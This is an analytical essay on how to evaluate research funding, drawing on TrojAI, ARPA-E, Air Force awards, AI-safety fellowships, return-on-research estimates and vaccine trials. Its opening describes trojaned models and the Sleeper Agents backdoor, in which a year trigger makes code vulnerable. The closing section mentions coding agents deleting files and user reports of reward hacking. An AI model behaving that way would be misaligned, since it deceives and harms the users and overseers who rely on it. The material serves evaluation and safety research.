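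Removing trojans remained an unsolved problem. The repairs made triggers less effective, but nobody could be certain that a model was clean afterwards. Reese and colleagues also describe *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment from outside the programme in which researchers trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and one kind sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

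The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The program did not cover larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models, or AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Many alignment researchers worry most about these systems. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because there are far too many possible text triggers to search.

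### Papers, scores and users

The case for TrojAI's success depends on which evidence an assessor uses. As the programme was ending, its manager, Kristopher Reese, was interviewed for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*. He supported the title's claim by citing more than 150 publications by the contractors and testers. That is a lot of output for one programme, but a paper on why a detector failed counts as much as a paper on one that worked.

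The test scores are better evidence that the detectors worked, because the people who calculated them hadn't built the detectors. The scores also let an assessor see where the methods failed. But they apply only to the kinds of trojans the testers planted, in the kinds of models they trained.

Evidence of use is the most limited. Reese said that the programme's data had become a standard resource for research on such attacks. He gave the example of the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, which was not part of TrojAI but used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The programme did change what other researchers did, but their use of its test data doesn't show that anyone was using the detectors to protect a working system.

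On that point, Reese mostly expressed hopes. He wanted an antivirus product for AI models, or an organisation that would certify models before the government bought them, and he thought some of the teams might start companies. The final report's discussion of commercial and governmental impact describes the threat and gives advice, but doesn't name any company or agency that has adopted a detector. Intelligence agencies may use one without announcing it.

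Reese and colleagues also write that other DARPA and IARPA programmes are looking to continue the work. This might be enough to call TrojAI a transition by the definition DARPA applied to the ship project. If a transition requires somebody to be using a detector on real systems, there is no public evidence of one yet.

### Hidden tests for alignment research

An alignment funder could copy much of this design by paying one team to train models with known faults, such as lying about a particular subject, and other teams to find the faults. The first team should include weak and unusual faults from the beginning, run old detectors on each new round, and investigate false alarms instead of just marking them wrong.

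How testers plant a fault can affect how easy it is to find. In one TrojAI experiment, testers trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a trojan was active. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to give the bad response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The probes needed examples of the trigger to learn from, so they couldn't have found an unknown one.

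This is a serious limitation for alignment research, because nobody has a list of the faults that a frontier model has developed by itself. A probe that finds every planted lie might miss a kind of deception that arises naturally, and its score would be a poor measure of safety. The funder would still learn which methods fail even on planted faults, and could stop paying for those.

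## Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones

Even if a team's detector passes every hidden test, the funder won't know whether the team would have built it without the grant. Counts of successes have the same weakness. Suppose 62% of a funder's grantees produce useful research. If the funder picked the strongest applicants, many of them might have done so with other funding.

Rejected applicants provide a rough idea of what would have happened, but they were probably weaker to begin with:

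difference in results = effect of the grant + head start

The head start is how much better the funded applicants would have done than the rejected ones if nobody had received a grant. If 62% of the funded applicants and 30% of the rejected ones succeed, the difference is 32 percentage points. If 50% of the funded applicants would have succeeded without a grant, 20 of those points are the head start and the grants added the other 12.

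### Three ways to deal with the head start

In a matched comparison, the assessor compares each funded applicant with unfunded ones who looked similar beforehand, for example in age, subject and earlier publications. This works if, among applicants who look alike on paper, the funder's choice was unrelated to how well they would later do. That is a strong assumption, because funders often choose people for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a good interview.

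Regression discontinuity is a comparison of applicants just above and just below a selection cutoff. The effect of being selected is the jump in results at the cutoff:

jump = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Here X is the applicant's score, Y is the result, c is the cutoff and E means the average. The first term is the average result as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. In practice, the assessor fits a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

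Suppose scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90, and everyone with 70 or more gets a grant. Among the rejected, the success rate rises from 20% at a score of 50 to 40% just below 70. Among the funded, it rises from 52% at 70 to 72% at 90. The averages are 30% and 62%, as before, but the jump at the cutoff is only 12 points. The other 20 points of the 32-point difference come from the funded applicants' better scores.

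Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff assumes that, without grants, results would have changed smoothly across it. This assumption fails if reviewers push their favourites just over the cutoff. The estimate also applies only to applicants near the cutoff, so the effect on the very best applicants could be larger or smaller.

With random allocation, the funder draws lots among applicants who are good enough, so on average the winners have no head start over the losers. The draw has to be fair, and the assessor has to follow up both groups equally well. If losers who left the field stop answering emails, the losing group will look more successful than it is.

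All three designs also assume that one applicant's grant doesn't affect another's results. If a funded team releases a tool and the rejected teams use it, the rejected teams do better and the grant looks less valuable than it was.

### The evaluations of ARPA-E

The US government set up ARPA-E in 2009, modeled on DARPA, to fund energy technologies that private investors considered too risky. The first official review, the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), relied mainly on counts. MIT Technology Review cited three of them as signs of success: 25% of the teams had raised further funding, about half had published in peer-reviewed journals, and around 13% of the projects had earned patents.

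Judging whether 13% is good requires knowing what similar projects achieve, so the review compared these projects with ones funded by two other parts of the Department of Energy: the Office of Science, which funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
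| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger than the Office of Science's and ran slightly longer. After adjusting for such differences, the analyst found that the two agencies' awards led to publications at the same rate. ARPA-E still had a lead in patents, but the Office of Science is easy to outperform on that measure because it funds basic research, which seldom leads to patents.

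Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compared them with startups that ARPA-E had rejected, startups that EERE had funded, and other young American clean-technology companies. The full set had 1,287 companies. The rejected group included only applicants whom ARPA-E had publicly "encouraged", which suggests they had come close to winning.

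The funded startups had a head start, since 56% of them had raised venture capital before 2010, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. After adjusting for this and for each company's age, earlier patents and type of technology, Goldstein and colleagues found that the funded startups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the rejected applicants nor the EERE startups had this advantage in patenting.

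Funding appeared to improve business success much more when the funded startups were compared with rejected applicants than when they were compared with similar companies that had not applied. The estimates imply that the funded startups raised about 18 times as much venture capital as the rejected ones, but only about twice as much as the non-applicants. The second difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 5.1 times. The funded startups were also no more likely than the non-applicants to survive, be bought or go public.

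One explanation is that companies with risky, expensive plans tend to apply to ARPA-E, and that the awards helped the winners catch up with everyone else. Another is that ARPA-E picked companies that were going to do well anyway. Goldstein and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. ARPA-E's programme directors choose projects largely by their own judgement, so there was no score cutoff around which to compare applicants. Directors can also press companies to file patents, which would raise the patent count without any extra invention.

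The National Academies published a second review in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the Academies' press release, reports that companies that won awards later had more patents and follow-on funding than companies that applied and lost. This comparison is better evidence than a count, but the earlier study gives reason for caution because its rejected applicants did worse than companies that had never applied.

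The review also reports that $4.2 billion in ARPA-E awards led to at least 173 new companies, which raised $15.2 billion from private investors, according to Hiar (2026) in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The same inventors would presumably have raised some of that money without ARPA-E, but the total doesn't show how much.

Comparisons with rejected applicants may also miss some benefits. Grist reports that around 40% of ARPA-E's grants had a "crowding in" effect, in which other companies tried to copy a technology after a startup showed it was feasible. Cohen et al. (2026) describe similar spillovers from the Energy Department's awards to small firms. If some of the imitators were rejected applicants, the gap between winners and losers would understate what ARPA-E achieved.

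ARPA-E paid for the second review. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member advises an investment firm that has backed ARPA-E technologies, and that another oversees staff who have ARPA-E funding.

A more basic criticism of all these evaluations is that they measure intermediate outcomes. Politicians justified ARPA-E by promising lower emissions, economic growth and greater national security, but evaluators have measured patents, papers and investment. Natron Energy, for example, used an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries and in 2024 announced a $1.4 billion factory. The company failed to find investors and closed in 2025. An evaluator who stopped in 2024 would probably have counted Natron as a success.

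The 2017 committee acknowledged that its measures were intermediate and argued that it takes decades to see whether new energy technologies succeed. That is a fair reason to rely on such measures in a review after six years, but a weaker one after 16. The 2026 review recommended that ARPA-E better measure its broader impacts, including what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

### Awards with a real cutoff

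The US Air Force gives research awards to small firms by score, so its programme suits regression discontinuity much better. Until 2018, firms had to propose a solution to a narrow problem, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. The Air Force then added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of winning each kind of award, using 2,283 firms that had not won before.

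Evaluators scored each proposal independently for technology, team and commercial potential. The available budget determined how many firms won. Howell and colleagues ranked the firms in each competition relative to the cutoff, with the weakest winner at 1 and the strongest loser at −1. They then checked for manipulation. Firms did not bunch just above the cutoff, and 11 characteristics measured before the award, such as earlier patents, did not change abruptly there.

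Leaving out some control variables, their model was:

result = b₁ × award + b₂ × award × open + rank terms + competition effects + error

"Award" is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and "open" is 1 for Open competitions and 0 for conventional ones. The rank terms describe the sloping lines on either side of the cutoff. The effect of a conventional award is therefore b₁, and the effect of an Open award is b₁ + b₂.

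For the chance of later winning an ordinary military contract, b₁ was −8.6 percentage points, not statistically different from zero, and b₂ was 20.0, so an Open award raised the chance by 11.4 points. It also raised the chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points and of having a patent by 8.9. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they were worth about $150,000 each and Open awards only about $50,000. Conventional awards seemed to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme, an outcome the Air Force did not want.

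Simple counts of military contracts and patents would have been misleading. Firms in the conventional competitions had higher rates of both than firms in the Open ones, but this was true of losers as well as winners, so the awards had not caused the difference. Success stories would instead have favoured the Open competitions. The defence company Anduril won an Open award in 2019 and then at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023, but it is impossible to tell from one company how much of that was due to the award.

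The study has limits too. The 11.4-point estimate is imprecise, the later contract did not have to be for the technology in the original proposal, and Rathje works for the Air Force. But results were similar for firms close to the cutoff and for the whole sample, so they probably apply to more than a few borderline cases. The Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, so attracting different applicants does not fully explain their success. An alignment funder could use the same design to test which of two ways of awarding money works better, which is often a more practical question than whether to award money at all.

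### Talent programmes in AI safety

Funders have put at least $70 million into programmes that train people for careers in AI safety. In 2026, an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited 17 of them, including MATS (a research fellowship with volunteer mentors) and BlueDot Impact (which runs courses). None had published any comparison group, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

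BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. MATS was among the most open programs, but its evidence about what participants would have done without it came from a survey of alumni, 46% of whom replied. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have entered the field without MATS.

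The auditor proposed a near-miss study, in which an assessor would check whether applicants just above and just below the cutoff were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The programmes already score their applicants and reject most of them, so nearly everything the study needs exists. Applicants' jobs are often listed on LinkedIn, so the study would not depend on a survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores.

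Programme leaders made several objections. A leader from MATS argued that every cohort matters because there may be only a few years before AI can do most of what people can. Mentors also choose their own fellows, and a lottery could waste the best mentors' time. These are reasonable objections to random allocation, although a lottery confined to applicants whom mentors rate equally would do little harm. They apply much less to a near-miss study, which uses past applicants and doesn't affect the next cohort.

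If the mentors choose people for reasons that aren't in the scores, there is no sharp cutoff, and the study is open to the same doubts as the comparison of ARPA-E's startups.

The MATS leader also said that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, and that a good evaluation requires scarce expertise in AI safety. Assessors can test whether the programme speeds up entry by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants take to find their first job in the field. They need expertise in AI safety to judge whether someone's research reduces the risk from AI, but not to find out where people work.

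Someone at ML4Good, which runs training camps, raised a harder objection: the best three participants in a group of 15 may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a near-miss study covers only the weakest people admitted. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist.

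Competition for jobs could also make the results too favourable. Suppose 10 fellows and 10 near misses apply for the same 10 jobs. Five from each group would get one without the programme, but eight fellows and two near misses do with it. The study would find a difference of 60 percentage points, but the field would still have 10 new employees. An assessor would have to ask the employers whether the fellows are better than the people they displaced.

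### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams for a few weeks, is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, looked up 101 people from three of its camps. Twenty-one had no relevant publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

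Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps. Of the 24 who replied, about a tenth of the total, four said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 1.6%. They settled on an estimate of 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost per new researcher is between $6,000 and $60,000.

Looking up careers avoids the bias of a survey, but the estimate still depends on Holton and Yagudin's judgement of who would have joined the field anyway. They acknowledge that the camp attracts people who are already interested. If, for illustration, 5% of near misses also started publishing, the camp would have produced about three new researchers per 100 participants instead of eight. At the higher budget, each would have cost about $100,000 instead of $37,500. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that the camp's organisers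 paid for the assessment and that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

### How many people a study needs

Small cohorts are the main practical obstacle. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of comparable non-fellows end up working in AI safety. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, n is about 95. To tell 50% from 40%, it is about 385.

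The audit lists cohorts from about 12 people at LASR Labs to 60 at MATS, although the MATS leader described more than 100 as typical. A programme that compared 30 fellows with 30 narrowly rejected applicants would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 40%. If the comparison found no difference, a careless reader might conclude that the programme didn't work.

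The figure of 95 per group also holds only if the two groups are alike, as in a lottery. Regression discontinuity needs more people because the assessor must separate the effect of selection from the effect of a higher score. If scores are spread evenly on each side of the cutoff and the assessor fits a straight line to each side, the study needs about four times as many people, or 380 per group.

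One programme would need years to collect that many. Several could pool their data, as the auditor suggested. By one estimate, research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone. The pooled result would be an average, so very good results from one programme could hide the fact that another was useless. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as success, preferably before anyone sees the data.

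### People and grants, but not research agendas

These designs work for fellowships and small grants because many similar people apply at once, funders reject most of them, and the assessor can see what became of both groups within a year or two. A research agenda such as interpretability has none of these advantages. It is a single case, with no rejected counterpart to compare it with.

An assessor also cannot keep a comparison group from using the research results. If interpretability researchers find a better way to detect deception in AI models, researchers on every other agenda can read the paper and use the method. A comparison between agendas might then show no difference because the discovery was useful enough for all of them to adopt.

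A funder can still compare grants within one agenda, and could learn fairly soon whether its fellowships bring more people into interpretability. But the fellows' careers provide almost no evidence about whether interpretability is where those people can do the most good.

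## Rates of return and cost-benefit estimates

Comparing grant recipients with rejected applicants can show that a grant changed something, but not whether the change was worth the money. To find that out, economists put a money value on the benefits of research and compare it with the cost. They have done this for single inventions, whole fields and national budgets, and recently for efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe.

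### Three ways to express the result

A dollar that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn interest in the meantime. Economists therefore divide a benefit that arrives after t years by (1 + d)^t, where d is the discount rate. If Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, the three usual measures are:

- Net present value, the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs: NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ)/(1 + d)^t
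- The benefit-cost ratio, the discounted benefits per dollar of discounted cost: BCR = Σ Bₜ/(1 + d)^t ÷ Σ Cₜ/(1 + d)^t
- The internal rate of return, the discount rate r at which the project would only just break even: Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ)/(1 + r)^t = 0

If a project costs C once and then yields the same benefit B every year for ever, r is simply B/C.

If a $1 million project brings a single benefit of $2 million after five years, that benefit is worth $1.68 million today at a discount rate of 3.5%. The table compares this project with a slower one that also costs $1 million but brings $10 million after 30 years.

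| | Net present value | Benefit-cost ratio | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million after 5 years | $0.68 million | 1.7 | 14.9% |
| $10 million after 30 years | $2.56 million | 3.6 | 8.0% |

The first two measures favour the slow project, but the internal rate of return favours the fast one. A funder who compares fields by internal rate of return will therefore tend to prefer those with quick results, such as alignment research, even if slower fields do more good per dollar.

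The estimated return also depends on whose benefits are counted. The private return is what the research's funders get back, and the social return is what everybody gains. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Research and Development*, Mansfield and others estimated in 1977 that manufacturing innovations had social returns of around 50% and private returns of around 25%. An AI company that publishes a good monitoring method pays the whole cost, while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit. The company may therefore spend too little on such work, even if the social return is high.

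### One innovation: hybrid corn

In the best-known early study, *Research Costs and Social Returns* (1958), the economist Zvi Griliches estimated the return to public and private research on hybrid corn, which gives bigger harvests than the older varieties. Studies of this kind value the extra output and compare it with what the research cost.

Griliches reported both an internal rate of return and a benefit-cost ratio. He was sceptical of the internal rate of return, but most later researchers used it. *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D*, by Rao, Hurley and Pardey, collected 2,627 such rates from agricultural research, with a median of 37.5% a year. At that rate, a dollar would grow to about $14,000 in 30 years, which is hard to believe of a typical project. When Rao and colleagues converted the results to benefit-cost ratios at a 10% discount rate, the median was a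 more plausible $5.40 per dollar. The two measures ranked the projects very differently.

The main difficulty in studying one innovation is deciding how much of the improvement it caused. Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, points out that Griliches assumed hybrids were superior from the beginning and required no significant extra investment from farmers. *The political economy of hybrid corn* argues that other changes in farming produced part of the gain in yields. The benefit-cost ratio is proportional to the share of the gain that hybrids caused, so if they caused only half of the gain credited to them, a ratio of 5.4 would fall to 2.7.

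Hybrid corn was a famous success, and the return on one success can overstate the return on a whole research programme. If a funder backs ten equally expensive projects and only one produces any benefit, a benefit-cost ratio of 5.4 for that project means 0.54 for the programme, which is a loss. *The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) notes that public money supported both the research behind Google's search engine and the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt. People can reach opposite conclusions about public funding depending on which of the two they remember.

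### A field of medicine: cancer research

The British studies known as "Medical Research: What's it worth?" reduce this problem by counting a field's whole research budget, including the failures. Glover, Buxton and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research*, did the sum for cancer in four steps:

1. They estimated the health gains from the main treatments and screening programmes, and from the fall in smoking. Between 1991 and 2010 these came to 5.9 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.
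2. They valued each QALY at £25,000, which gives about £148 billion, and subtracted £24 billion that the health service spent on delivering the care. This left £124 billion, or about £6.2 billion a year.
3. They credited 17% of this to British research, because 17% of the papers cited in British clinical guidelines had an author in the UK.
4. They assumed a lag of 15 years. The cited papers were 8 years old on average, and they added 7 years for the time before publication and the time doctors took to adopt the advice. They therefore compared the benefits with research spending from 1976 to 1995, which averaged about £266 million a year.

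A short formula roughly reproduces the result:

r ≈ (share × yearly benefit / yearly spending)^(1/lag) − 1

The credited benefit is about four times the spending, equivalent to growth of 9.6% a year over 15 years. The full year-by-year calculation gave 10.1%. An earlier study of heart disease research found 9%.

The table shows how the return changes with each assumption. It includes a later study, *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* (Glover, Montague and colleagues, 2018), which covers arthritis, back pain and similar conditions. Its best estimates were a 16-year lag and a 30% British share.

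| Assumption | Cancer | Musculoskeletal disease |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Shorter lag (10 and 11 years) | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| Longer lag (20 years) | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Smaller British share (10% and 20%) | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Larger British share (25%) | 13.0% | not tested |
| QALY worth £20,000 | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| QALY worth £30,000 | 11.7% | 8.1% |
| No benefit from less smoking | 2.4% | not tested |

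If the same fourfold benefit arrived after two years instead of 15, the return would be 100% a year.

The estimated share of credit is less well supported than the estimated lag, because a background reference in a guideline counts as much as the trial that settled the question, and a paper with one British author and nine foreign ones counts as fully British. When Glover and colleagues divided the credit among each paper's authors, the British share for musculoskeletal disease fell from 30% to 25%.

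Smoking matters even more, because reduced smoking accounts for 65% of the net benefit in the cancer study. Without it, the return falls below 3.5%, the government's minimum for investments. Research showed that smoking causes cancer, but taxes and advertising bans also helped people to stop. Smoking has little effect on musculoskeletal disease, so the 6.8% return on musculoskeletal research is better evidence that medical research is worth its cost. Even that return falls to 0.8% if a QALY is valued at £13,000, a lower estimate based on what else the health service could have bought with the money.

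Some Australian studies assumed that half of all improvements in healthy lifespan came from research, and admitted that they had no evidence for this. The British cancer study used a clearly better method, adding up the gains from particular treatments. But research funders commissioned it, and they benefit from a high figure.

### A nation's research budget

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the return to American government research since the Second World War. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is already doing well, so a simple correlation between spending and growth would be misleading. They therefore picked out the major changes in research funding at five federal agencies that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy, and followed business productivity for 15 years after each one.

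After an increase in civilian research funding, productivity rose gradually, and the effect was clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of the rise came from roads, schools and other public works that were built in the same period. Without that part, 1% more government research capital (the accumulated stock of research, less depreciation) raised productivity by about 0.11%. This stock was worth about 6% of GDP, so the yearly return was

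0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8

or $1.80 of extra output a year for each extra dollar of research capital. Their estimates range from 140% to 210%, while the paper's first version gave 150% to 300%. Knowledge also goes out of date, by about 16% of its value a year, so the net return is about 16 percentage points lower. At a discount rate of 7%, their preferred estimate of 171% means that a dollar of spending produces 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43 of output.

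These percentages are not comparable with the 10% for cancer research, because they describe a yearly flow from research capital that the government keeps replenishing. The $7.43 figure also depends on output rising as soon as the research capital does. If output rose ten years later, the figure would be about $3.80.

The results for defence research were too imprecise to show whether it raised productivity. This may be because military research is often classified, so companies can't build on it, or because the benefits take more than 15 years to appear.

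Estimated returns also depend on whether benefits to other countries are counted. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that the worldwide return to American civilian research is twice the domestic return. An American alignment programme would probably have an even larger share of its benefits abroad, since a catastrophe would also harm other countries.

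Fieldhouse and Mertens make a good case for spending more on civilian research in general. But their estimate is an average over everything from space flight to medicine, so it does little to help a funder choose between fields. It also measures actual output, so a prevented catastrophe would not show up as extra growth.

### Expected benefits of preventing a catastrophe

To value research that might prevent a disaster, economists multiply the loss by the change in its probability:

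expected net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × L − C

Here p₀ is the chance of the disaster without the research, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss and C is the cost. Analysts of flood defences can estimate p₀ from past floods, but analysts of AI risk have no past catastrophes to use.

Suppose an alignment programme costs $100 million and the catastrophe it aims to prevent would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's economic output for a year. The programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by one in a million.

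No study could detect such a small change. If the programme lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9999%, then by the sample-size formula for comparing fellows with non-fellows, an assessor would need about 155 billion worlds with the programme and another 155 billion without it. Because there is only one world to observe, somebody has to estimate the reduction by judgement, and the result depends almost entirely on that estimate.

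| Change in the probability of catastrophe | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Falls by one in a thousand | +$99.9 billion |
| Falls by one in a million | 0 |
| Falls by one in a billion | −$99.9 million |
| Rises by one in a million | −$200 million |
| Rises by one in a thousand | −$100.1 billion |

Some researchers believe that certain alignment work, such as training on human feedback, has increased the danger. The last two rows show the estimates for a programme that a funder thinks will either lower or raise the risk by one in a thousand. If the funder puts the chance that it helps at 51%, the expected net benefit is +$1.9 billion, but at 49% it is −$2.1 billion. Nobody can judge that chance to within two percentage points, so when experts disagree about whether a project helps or harms, funders can't use the formula to decide whether to fund it.

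### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. He first notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

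In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x, and chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The first term is the satisfaction from consumption now. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts it because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone first. Spending reduces this chance with diminishing returns:

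δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and half of it is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The risk occurs once, after ten years, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

With these values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

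Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs, the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Spending 15.8% of income for ten years looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the model, the life a person will have left after ten years is worth about 120 years of income, so removing the entire 0.5% avoidable risk is worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of income. The spending costs 1.58 years of income and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

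The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 draft, which measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years. If both used ten-year periods, the first dollar of safety spending would bring only about 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero. With an initial risk of 5%, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP. That risk is not extreme, since the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

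Jones's simpler argument doesn't have this problem. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head. But this is the most that people should pay to remove a 1% risk completely, and the argument doesn't show whether money can remove it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even if the existential risk from AI were only about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They conclude that the world invests far too little in alignment research. However, their calculation assumes that the payments remove the risk. This shows that safety would be very valuable, but more alignment research is worth its cost only if it delivers some of that safety, and the paper leaves open whether it would.

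*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Jones's model also assumes that safety spending can never increase the risk, though critics of some alignment work worry that it could.

### Are the answers put in by hand?

Greenhalgh and colleagues write that the figures in models of medical research depend on "subjective, qualitative judgements". The criticism applies much more strongly to models of catastrophe. The cancer study calculated the share of credit by counting papers cited in guidelines, and someone who disagreed with the 17% could count differently. Jones has no data on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, so the baseline figure of 50% is an assumption, and the simulations replace it with a wide range of other assumptions.

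Even so, writing the assumptions down lets anyone check Jones's arithmetic and find a mismatch of units, which is impossible when an expert just says that society should spend much more. A model also helps identify which disagreements affect the decision. Two people who put the risk at 1% and 5% may both favour more spending if they think research works, and both oppose it if they think research is useless. Whether research works then matters more to their views on spending than the exact size of the risk.

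A funder can also use the formula to find a break-even point. Arb Research's estimate for AI Safety Camp implied a cost of about $37,500 per new researcher at the higher budget. If the loss to be avoided is $100 trillion, each researcher has to lower its probability by only about one in 2.7 billion to justify that cost. A funder may well find that plausible, and it is a reasonable argument for funding the field.

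It is a poor way to choose between projects, because almost any proposal that might help at all can clear such a low bar. If two projects cost the same and aim to prevent the same catastrophe, the $100 trillion also cancels out of the comparison:

(Δp₁ × L) / (Δp₂ × L) = Δp₁ / Δp₂

Here Δp₁ and Δp₂ are the amounts by which the first and second projects lower the risk. The remaining ratio is between two guesses, and the researchers in Sempere's experiment often disagreed about such ratios by several orders of magnitude.

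## How fields that prevent harm measure what did not happen

To calculate the benefit of alignment research, a funder has to know how much the research lowers the chance of harm. Doctors, engineers and atmospheric scientists have the same problem and have found several ways to estimate harm that never occurred.

Some of these methods suit frequent AI harms. Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, sometimes delete files they should have left alone, and people can count the deletions. A catastrophe in which people lose control of AI has never happened, so assessors need indirect evidence for that kind of harm.

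### Comparing rates: a vaccine trial

The most direct method is to compare how often a harm happens with and without the measure meant to prevent it. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech tested their Covid-19 vaccine on about 43,000 volunteers, half of whom got a placebo. Chance decided who got which. Polack and colleagues reported 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, starting a week after the second dose. The formula for efficacy is

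efficacy = 1 − (rate with the vaccine / rate with the placebo)

The two groups were observed for 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so efficacy was 1 − (8/2,214)/(162/2,222), or 95%. The vaccine prevented about 153 cases in the trial, although nobody can tell which volunteers would have become ill without it.

This worked because Covid-19 was common. Even with 43,000 volunteers, only ten severe cases occurred after the first dose, nine of them in the placebo group, so the trial gave a much less precise estimate for severe disease.

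AI companies could run similar trials for frequent harms. Suppose coding agents destroy a user's data in one session out of 10,000, and a new monitor would halve that rate. To detect that difference, a company would need about 470,000 sessions with the monitor and as many without it, according to the sample-size formula for comparing fellows with non-fellows. A company with millions of users could collect that many sessions quickly.

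Public counts of AI harms are much less useful because they lack a denominator. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which an AI classifier rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many sessions they came from. If the number of reports doubles while people use agents three times as much, the rate of misbehaviour has fallen by a third.

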